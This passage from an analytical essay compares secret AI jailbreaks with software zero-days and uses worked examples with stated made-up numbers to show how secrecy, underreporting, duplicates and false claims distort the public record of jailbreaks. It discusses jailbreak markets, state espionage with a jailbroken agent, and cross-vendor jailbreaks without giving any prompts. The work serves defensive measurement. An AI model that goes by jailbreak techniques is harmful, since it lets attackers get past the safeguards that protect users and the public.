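Developers can also break a jailbreak by accident when they retrain or replace a model. In RAND's sample, code rewrites removed 21 flaws that nobody had publicly identified. Hosted AI models change much faster than most software, and ChatGPT has existed for only four years, so no jailbreak of it has had time to reach RAND's 6.9-year average. Applying RAND's lifetimes to hosted models would therefore greatly exaggerate how long a secret jailbreak lasts, although the general trick behind it could survive several generations of models.

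Outsiders rarely find the flaws in a private stock. Ablon and Bogart suggest this may be because the flaws are very hard to find, or because there are so many that two searchers seldom find the same one. If there are that many, repairing one protects people only a little, because attackers will find another.

The FAR.AI tests showed that jailbreaks are abundant for weakly defended AI models, so a secret one adds almost nothing to what an attacker can already do. They produced no universal jailbreak for the best-defended models, so secrecy might matter there.

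In software, finding and patching flaws seems to make it harder for attackers to find others. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) reached this conclusion by studying Chrome's open-source base and Firefox, using the chance that a flaw would be rediscovered to measure how hard it was to find. Nobody seems to have published an equivalent measurement for jailbreaks.

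A phone exploit gives its buyer access to another person's messages, which may be impossible to get any other way, whereas a jailbreak gives its holder answers from a model. Someone who wants those answers can often use a weaker model, hire a programmer or do the work themselves, which probably explains much of the price gap between the two. The AI flaws most like a phone exploit are those that let someone hijack another person's AI agent, since the agent may have access to its owner's email or bank account.

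### Where the parallel is stronger

Jailbreaks for open-weight models resemble the 13 flaws that RAND calls immortal, which will never be patched because they are in software that its makers no longer update. A developer can't patch a copy of a model that someone has already downloaded, even if the jailbreak is published. This has little practical importance for today's open models, because anyone can already get versions that don't refuse requests. It would matter more if a developer found a way to release open models with guardrails that people couldn't easily remove.

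A developer's view of its own servers is also limited. Bilge and Dumitras found old attacks because Symantec's records went back to long before the flaws became public. An AI developer that learns of a new jailbreak could search its logs for earlier uses in the same way, but some logs cover only a short period. If a jailbreak had been in use for 312 days, a search of Azure's 30 days of stored prompts would miss the first nine months, and might miss the jailbreak entirely if the user had stopped. Someone who asks only a few questions a month could easily go unnoticed.

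Some jailbreaks work on several companies' models. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) described two that worked on a number of AI services with almost identical wording. CERT/CC gave them a reference number and published a notice, as it does for software flaws. The nearest software equivalent is a flaw in a shared library such as OpenSSL, which exposes many unrelated websites at once. Each AI company has to repair its own model, so such a jailbreak could keep working elsewhere long after the first repair, and a buyer could switch to another company's model if one blocked it.

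States fit the comparison best. They can pay experts to search for months, need no customers, and can keep a jailbreak for a few important uses. They already do this with software. According to Google, groups linked to China have been the most prolific state users of zero-days for nearly a decade, and there are signs that they have become better at developing exploits and sharing them with each other. A jailbreak shared this way would not appear on a forum.

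The comparison may also become closer as guardrails improve. Attackers once needed a single flaw to break into a phone, but several of the attacks that Google uncovered in 2025 combined three or more. SecurityWeek partly attributes the very high prices to these stronger defences. The best-defended AI models now also have several layers of defence, and a jailbreak has to get past all of them. OpenAI's decision to double its reward for biology jailbreaks is a small sign of the same trend, though nobody is offering millions for a jailbreak.

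### Do brokers or governments buy jailbreaks?

There seems to be no public evidence that an exploit broker or a government has bought a jailbreak or keeps a stock of them for attacks. This absence is weak evidence that it doesn't happen. Brokers advertise for phone exploits to attract finders, so a standing public offer for jailbreaks would be fairly easy to notice, but a private deal would be harder to detect. The group that supplied RAND's data is still anonymous, and the public learned what Williams had been selling only because investigators caught him.

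On the criminal side, the evidence consists of offers and requests. ZeroFox found a seller who claimed to have jailbreaks for most major models, and a member of a vetted forum offered to pay for help with Claude. Nobody has documented a completed sale of a secret technique to one exclusive buyer.

Governments have working jailbreaks, including those the UK AI Security Institute builds in its tests, but that work is meant to improve defences. The state-backed group that used Claude Code for espionage in 2025 used an old jailbreaking technique.

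Jailbreaks would also be hard for a broker to trade. Ablon and Bogart describe exploit leases of about two years, but a seller could probably not promise that a jailbreak would work on a hosted model for even two months. The customer could not test it privately before paying. If the developer blocked it the next day, neither side could easily tell whether the seller had resold it, the customer had used it carelessly, or the developer had updated its filters. Selling access through a wrapper, as criminal services do, avoids some of these problems, but an intelligence agency is unlikely to send its questions through a stranger's server.

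Many governments would have little need to buy jailbreaks, since they could easily pay experts for the hours it takes to develop a new one. A government could also run an open-weight model on its own computers, or ask a domestic developer for a version with fewer restrictions. A government would have the strongest motive to seek jailbreaks if it had no legal access to the best hosted models and those models could do something that no open model could. Such a government might hire jailbreakers directly, as some already employ people to find software flaws, and the only public trace would then be an ordinary job.

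## How secrecy skews the public record, with worked numbers

Jailbreaks found by a salaried government employee, or by a hobbyist who loses her notes, never enter the public record. Some kinds of jailbreak probably go unreported more often than others, because finders have the most reason to hide the ones worth most to a criminal or a spy. If every kind went unreported equally often, the record would be too small but would still show the right proportions.

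A little arithmetic shows how far this could distort the record. Divide jailbreaks into classes, such as minor ones and ones useful to criminals. For each class:

jailbreaks in the record = jailbreaks found × reporting rate

Nobody has measured either quantity on the right-hand side, so the inputs in the four examples below are made up. The examples show how the distortion works, but their results are not estimates of its real size.

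Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, apply similar reasoning to incidents in which AI harms people. They point out that a raw count depends on how much people use a system, how often its use causes harm, and how likely people are to notice and report the harm. The count can therefore double even if the system has become no more dangerous.

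### Example 1: the wrong proportions

Suppose that in one year people find 80 minor jailbreaks and 20 that are useful to criminals. Half of the minor ones reach the public record, but only a tenth of the useful ones do.

| | Found | Reporting rate | In the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 80 | 0.5 | 40 |
| Useful to criminals | 20 | 0.1 | 2 |
| Share useful to criminals | 20% | | 5% |

Someone who reads the record would conclude that one jailbreak in 20 is serious, when the true share is one in five.

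The record also misses 58 of the 100 jailbreaks, but that alone does not distort the proportions. If finders reported both kinds at a rate of 0.1, the record would hold eight minor jailbreaks and two useful ones, which matches the true mix. In reality there is one useful jailbreak for every four minor ones, but the record shows one for every 20 because finders report the minor ones five times as often. A researcher who knew the ratio between the two reporting rates could correct the proportions without knowing either rate.

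Small differences at each step of reporting can produce a fivefold gap without any single step looking like a cover-up. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an incident must pass to enter a public database. In a version adapted to jailbreaks, somebody has to notice that the method works, recognise it as a flaw, keep a copy and tell someone. Then a researcher or database has to pick up the report, and it has to fit what they collect. If a minor jailbreak has a 90% chance of passing each filter, 53% of minor jailbreaks reach the record. If a useful one has a 70% chance, 12% do. Those are roughly the rates in the example.

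The figure of two useful jailbreaks in the record is an average. If each of the 20 has an independent 10% chance of being reported, there is a 12% chance that none is reported, in which case that year's record would show no useful jailbreaks.

### When the count moves and the flaws don't

If the reporting rate for useful jailbreaks falls from 0.1 to 0.05 the next year, the public record shows one on average instead of two. Useful jailbreaks seem to have halved, although people found 20 in both years. The chance that none are reported rises to 36%.

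Stronger guardrails could lower the share of jailbreaks that finders report, because a jailbreak that took weeks to find is worth hiding. Suppose a developer improves its guardrails so much that people find ten useful jailbreaks instead of 20, and that finders report 5% of them instead of 10%. The public record falls from two to 0.5 on average, a drop of 75%. The model would be safer, but a developer relying on the record would overstate the improvement, since the number of jailbreaks found fell by only 50%. If that number had instead doubled to 40 while the reporting rate halved, the record would have stayed at two on average, and the developer could have missed the increase.

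Something similar has happened with zero-days, this time because reporting improved. Stone (2022), in *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021*, reported that Google's Project Zero team's count of zero-days known to have been used by attackers rose from 25 in 2020 to a record 58 in 2021. She attributed the rise mainly to better detection and disclosure. Apple and Google's Android team had just begun to state in their security notices when attackers were already using a flaw. Without those labels, the public would probably not have learned of 12 of the 58, because the people who reported them had chosen to stay anonymous. The labels therefore account for about a third of the increase of 33. The number of organisations and people credited with finding such attacks also doubled, from 10 to 20.

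A year's count keeps changing after the year ends. Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) puts the 2021 total at 69, 11 more than Stone had counted, presumably because further cases had come to light. It reports a fall to 41 in 2022 but warns that this doesn't show that security improved. Better defences could reduce the count by making exploits more expensive, but so could slower detection, or slow patching that lets attackers keep using publicly known flaws.

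Secrecy also skews comparisons between companies. Before 2021, Apple had acknowledged only one zero-day attack on Safari's browser engine, and only because an outside researcher had shared the information. In 2021, the first full year in which Apple labelled such attacks, it acknowledged seven. Anyone who compared Apple's record with that of a more open company in 2020 would have been comparing their disclosure policies. The same caution applies to AI developers' misuse reports.

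Mengesha and colleagues recommend studying trends because a constant bias largely cancels out. In the example, if the reporting rate stayed at 0.1, a fall from two to one would suggest that serious finds had halved. This approach is sensible for many harms, but the assumption of a constant reporting rate looks weak for jailbreaks. The larger rewards and new reporting channels of 2026 should raise reporting rates, while harder targets should lower them. Nobody knows which effect is larger, and the answer may differ between classes.

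### Example 2: what silence is worth

Developers and journalists often treat the absence of reports as good news. Whether it is depends on how many finders would have spoken up.

Imagine 200 models. Half are sound, meaning nobody could find a serious jailbreak for them, and half are flawed. Each flawed model has a 0.9 probability of someone finding its jailbreak. Assume for now that nobody makes false reports.

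In this example, 100 of 200 models are flawed, and finders discover flaws in 90 of them. If they report every find, 110 models have no report, and 100 of those are sound, so a model without a report has a 91% chance of being sound. If they report only a fifth of their finds, 18 flawed models get a report and 182 models have none. The chance that a model without a report is sound then falls to 55%, barely above the 50% it would be without the record.

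Assuming an even split between sound and flawed models may also be generous, since the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested up to late 2025. If only one model in ten were sound, the absence of a public report would raise a model's chance of being sound to 53% with full reporting, but only to 12% if finders reported a fifth of the flaws they found. A missing report is weaker evidence soon after a release. If a flaw would have had only a 30% chance of being found by then, a model without a report has a 59% chance of being sound, even with full reporting and an even split.

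Silence is more informative when many people would find the same flaw. Suppose ten people independently find each discovered jailbreak, and each reports it with a probability of one fifth. The chance that all ten keep quiet is about 11%, and silence now raises the chance that the model is sound to 84%. The public record is therefore better evidence about flaws that are easy to find, but it remains poor evidence about those that only a few people could find, especially if those people all work for the same employer.

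Mistakes of this kind are common in software. *Known unknowns*, an essay about software flaws, criticises people who see no urgency in a repair because there is "no evidence of use in the wild". The essay argues that they wrongly assume defenders can see most attacks. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI companies' disclosure policies, gives two reasons why a technical flaw might not become public promptly: the company may repair it quietly, or the attacker may never be caught. The silence is harmless to that company's users in the first case and dangerous in the second, but the public record looks the same in both.

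In *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, Herley (2016) argues that an observer can see a system fail but can never see that it is secure, because security is a claim about the future. A system without a known flaw might be secure, or it might have a flaw that no one has found yet. In the example, one genuine report is enough to prove that a model is flawed, while a continued lack of reports brings the probability that it is sound closer to 100% but never all the way.

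Herley's argument also counts against people who warn about secret jailbreaks. No observation can refute the claim that someone has a private jailbreak for a particular model, because its defenders can always reply that the holder is careful. Security firms can therefore sell protection based on the claim indefinitely. Herley points out that new attacks, even imagined ones, can always justify another defensive measure, but no observation can show that an old measure was unnecessary. He says he had used a six-letter lowercase password at a large online shop for 15 years without incident, which doesn't prove the password safe but doesn't support the usual warnings either.

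His remedy is to state a claim's conditions and time period, so that evidence could count against it. Claims such as "fifty experienced testers, with 40 hours each, found no universal jailbreak in March" and "a private jailbreak for this model will turn up in the developer's logs within a year" can be checked, whereas "nobody can jailbreak this model" can't be confirmed.

*Guarantees in Security* (2024) draws on the philosophy of science to propose that security claims should improve one counterexample at a time, as scientific theories do when an experiment contradicts them. This is reasonable, but it works only if people who have counterexamples share them. A developer that revises its claims after each published jailbreak will revise them too little if the best jailbreaks are never published.

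### Example 3: how large a private stock could be

The number of secret jailbreaks in existence at a given time depends on how many people find each year and on how long each one stays both secret and usable. It works like a guesthouse. If 24 guests arrive each year and each stays for a week, the house holds about half a guest on average. If each stays for 6.9 years, it holds 166. In general:

average stock = new secret jailbreaks per year × average lifetime in years

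| Lifetime of each secret jailbreak | Where the figure comes from | Average stock at 24 a year |
|---|---|---|
| One week | Jailbreaks that people share on criminal forums | 0.5 |
| Six months | Made up | 12 |
| 312 days | Zero-day attacks in Symantec's records | 21 |
| 6.9 years | Secret zero-days in RAND's sample | 166 |

The rate of discovery is the same in every row, but the stock of secret jailbreaks varies by a factor of more than 300. Estimates of how many exist therefore depend mostly on how long they are assumed to last.

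The zero-day figure of 6.9 years is almost certainly too high for hosted models. Even if jailbreaks did last that long on average, with a constant risk of loss, the stock would take years to build up, and a trade that began with ChatGPT four years ago would have accumulated only about 73 jailbreaks.

The one-week figure probably errs in the other direction. It describes prompts that people posted, and posting is often what gets a prompt blocked. Also, a finder who expects a trick to fail within days loses nothing by posting it, while a finder with a more durable trick has a reason to keep it secret. The shared jailbreaks would then be the short-lived ones, and their average lifetime would be a poor guide to how long the others last.

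A few long-lived jailbreaks can make up most of the stock. Suppose that people find 24 a year, of which 20 last a week and four last six months. On average, about 2.4 then work at any given time, and the four long-lived ones account for two of those. Someone who sampled new jailbreaks as they were found would correctly conclude that the typical one stops working within a week, but might miss the long-lived ones.

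If secret jailbreaks had a one-week lifetime and were discovered at random times, none would exist on about 63% of days, so a buyer who needed one continuously could not rely on this supply. If they had a six-month lifetime, there would almost always be several.

In the first example, the reporting rate for useful jailbreaks fell from 0.1 to 0.05. The number published halved, but the number unpublished rose only from 18 to 19. If none of the unpublished ones were reported privately to a developer, and lifetimes stayed the same, the secret stock would grow by about 6%. A fall in published jailbreaks is therefore a bad guide to how many secret ones there are. When reporting rates are already low, a small shift in finders' habits can change the public record a lot with little effect on the secret stock.

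### Example 4: estimating what nobody has listed

Biologists estimate the number of frogs in a pond without catching them all. They catch some, mark them and let them go, then catch another batch a week later and count the marked ones. If half of the second batch is marked, the first batch was probably about half of all the frogs. Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, suggests using the same method for software flaws.

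Two lists of jailbreaks can take the place of the two catches. Suppose a university team has collected 30 jailbreaks and a company has independently collected 20, and ten appear on both lists. Half of the company's jailbreaks were already on the university's list, so that list probably holds half of the total, and the total is 60:

estimated total = (first list × second list) ÷ number on both = (30 × 20) ÷ 10 = 60

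The two lists together contain 40 different jailbreaks, so an estimated 20 remain unlisted. Geer recommends a slightly different formula that corrects for small samples, which gives a total of about 58.

If another 40 jailbreaks are known only to people who never report anything, the true total is 100. The university still has 30, the company still has 20, and 10 are still on both lists, so the estimate is still 60. It would be 60 even if there were 4,000 such jailbreaks, because the calculation uses only those three numbers, and jailbreaks that could never appear on either list don't affect them.

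The method assumes that every frog is equally likely to be caught. In *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples*, Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier (2016) show that when this isn't true, very different hidden populations can fit the same lists equally well, so more sophisticated statistics can't recover the missing number from the lists alone. They propose estimating only the "observable population", meaning the members whose chance of appearing on at least one list exceeds some chosen threshold. In the example, 60 is a good estimate of the number of jailbreaks that people might report, but not of the number that exist.

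Even for reportable jailbreaks, the method needs conditions that would be hard to meet:

- **Independent lists.** If both teams copy prompts from the same public site, the overlap is too large. With 15 in common instead of ten, the estimate falls to 40.
- **An agreed idea of "the same" jailbreak.** If the teams count a reworded prompt as a new one, the overlap shrinks. With five in common, the estimate is 120.
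- **A stable population.** Frogs survive for a week between catches, but many shared jailbreaks don't.

Geer remarks that the most skilled finders of software flaws "are not talking". Earlier work on software design, which he summarises, grouped flaws of similar difficulty and estimated each group separately. That helps only if reviewers find some of the same flaws in each group. The group of most interest here would be jailbreaks for the best-defended models, and if their finders report nothing, there is no overlap to measure.

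Geer also describes a method that needs no marks. Hunters remove the frogs they catch, hunt again for the same length of time, and see how much the catch falls. If they catch 78 frogs in the first hunt and 57 in the second, the estimate is that the pond held about 290 at the start. A developer that repairs every reported jailbreak could try the same calculation with two rounds of a bounty programme. But the second round might produce fewer reports because a quarter of the finders had decided to keep their jailbreaks secret, and the calculation would still give about 290 even if the supply of jailbreaks were practically endless.

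#### Asking about the next report instead

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, estimate how likely the next user is to run into a defect that testing has missed, rather than estimating a total. They divide the number of defects that testers reported exactly once by the number of reports. If 200 reports include 30 defects that came up only once, the estimate is 15%. On average this overestimates the probability, because some of those 30 are familiar defects that happened to come up once.

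A developer could use this to judge how much it can still learn from incoming reports. The calculation depends on counting every encounter, so it doesn't work on a collection that lists each jailbreak once. Every entry would be a one-off, and the estimate would always be 100%. The estimate also applies only to people like those who reported, because a criminal who never files a report contributes neither a repeated jailbreak nor a new one.

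A total count of possible jailbreaks may not make sense. Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, argues from the theory of computation that modern software always contains more flaws to find. He recommends spending on fast repairs and resilient systems instead of trying to find the last flaw. Jailbreaks would need a separate argument, but a prompt can be worded in so many ways that the number of possible jailbreaks is plausibly unlimited too. The private stock is still meaningful, because the number of jailbreaks that somebody already knows is finite.

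A developer can also test for rare failures itself, without waiting for anyone to report them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a way to use 100 to 1,000 test questions to predict how badly a model would respond to the worst of up to 90,000. The prediction came within a factor of ten of the true risk 72% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers false confidence. The test questions also have to resemble the later ones, and a new kind of trick is, almost by definition, something the test did not sample.

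### What limits the bias

Rediscovery is probably the strongest limit on how much secrecy skews the record. A jailbreak reaches the record if any one of its finders reports it, so a low reporting rate can be enough when there are many finders. If each finder independently has a 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that it reaches the record is 10% with one finder, 41% with five and 88% with 20. Secrecy therefore hides difficult jailbreaks, which fewer people find, better than easy ones.

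Google's 2023 review reported more "bug collisions" among zero-days, in which attackers used the same flaws as each other or researchers reported flaws that attackers were already using. It gives no rate because nobody can measure one exactly. Published estimates for software flaws in general vary widely, and there seem to be none for jailbreaks.

The weak point in this argument is its assumption that finders act independently. Twenty employees of one intelligence agency would not each decide separately whether to report a jailbreak, and if all of them have to keep it secret, they count as one finder who never reports.

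Leaks work more slowly. They probably expose widely sold jailbreaks before long, but they have little effect on one that a single person uses alone.

The third limit is that much of what people keep secret isn't new. The jailbreaks that strangers could buy in 2023 closely resembled free ones, so the public lost little when they were left out of the record. Zero-days follow a similar pattern. Of the 41 in Google's count for 2022, 17 were variants of flaws that were already public, and Stone considered only two of the 58 from 2021 novel. A developer that repairs the whole weakness behind a published trick, instead of blocking one wording, would also disable some secret jailbreaks.

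But this evidence comes from attacks that somebody detected, so Example 1 applies. Google lists improved detection of variants as one possible reason for their growing share. If defenders recognise familiar attacks more easily than new ones, the recorded share of recycled flaws is too high, for the same reason that the recorded share of serious jailbreaks is too low. Suppose attackers use 50 recycled flaws and 50 new ones, and defenders detect 40% of the recycled ones and 10% of the new ones. Recycled flaws would then make up 20 of the 25 detected, or 80%, although their true share is 50%.

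### What inflates the record

The public record also contains entries that should not be there, and duplicates are the simplest kind. The OECD's AI incident monitor groups news articles in four-day windows, so an article that appears a month later may create a second entry for the same event. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents there, against 1,460 in the AI Incident Database, which relies on volunteers and human editors. The two draw on much the same kind of news coverage, so differences in method must explain a good part of the gap. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns of a similar problem in the notices that users send to online platforms, since several people may report the same thing. Charrier and colleagues note that when a single phone attack combines three or more flaws, their zero-day count includes each one.

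Entries in an incident database can represent very different numbers of cases. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Because some entries summarise many cases, the 12 represented between about 10,000 and 110,000 instances. The sixfold rise in entries is therefore a poor measure of the rise in harm.

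The people who compile the records also add biases. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found that, in one database, a single volunteer often supplies many of the articles about an incident. One of these volunteers stopped searching when new articles added nothing or time ran out. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), an analysis of 1,901 AI incidents, notes that databases built on media coverage overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. A jailbreak of ChatGPT in English is therefore more likely to get an entry than the same trick used on a smaller company's model in Vietnamese.

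False claims are the more serious problem for jailbreaks. Sellers invent them, and honest testers sometimes misjudge whether an answer was harmful. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) had a separate panel of judges review each apparent success to keep such mistakes out of its totals.

Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in a summary figure. Suppose the record from Example 1, with 40 minor jailbreaks and two useful ones, also contains eight false claims of useful ones. Ten of its 50 entries now appear useful, or 20%. This matches the true share, but eight of those ten are false, and the record still lacks 18 of the 20 real ones. Anyone who used it to choose which useful jailbreaks to defend against would mostly be working on methods that don't exist.

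False claims also weaken the inference in Example 2. If every model has a one in five chance of attracting a false claim, and finders report a fifth of real jailbreaks, then a model with at least one report has only a 63% chance of being flawed. A model with no reports still has a 55% chance of being sound, so a buyer or regulator would learn little from either a report or the lack of one.

Mengesha and colleagues argue that AI harms are so underreported that even a database with some double counting probably gives a reasonable minimum count. That seems fair for tested jailbreaks in research papers and bounty results, but it is a poor rule for claims on criminal forums, where false entries could easily outnumber the real jailbreaks missing from the database.

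False and duplicate reports are also easier to correct than missing ones. A developer that receives a doubtful claim can run the prompt, discard the report if it fails, and merge duplicates, but there is no comparable check for a jailbreak that nobody reported. Careful editing will therefore remove most of the false and duplicate reports but leave the gaps, so a cleaner record will tend to make serious jailbreaks look even rarer than they are.
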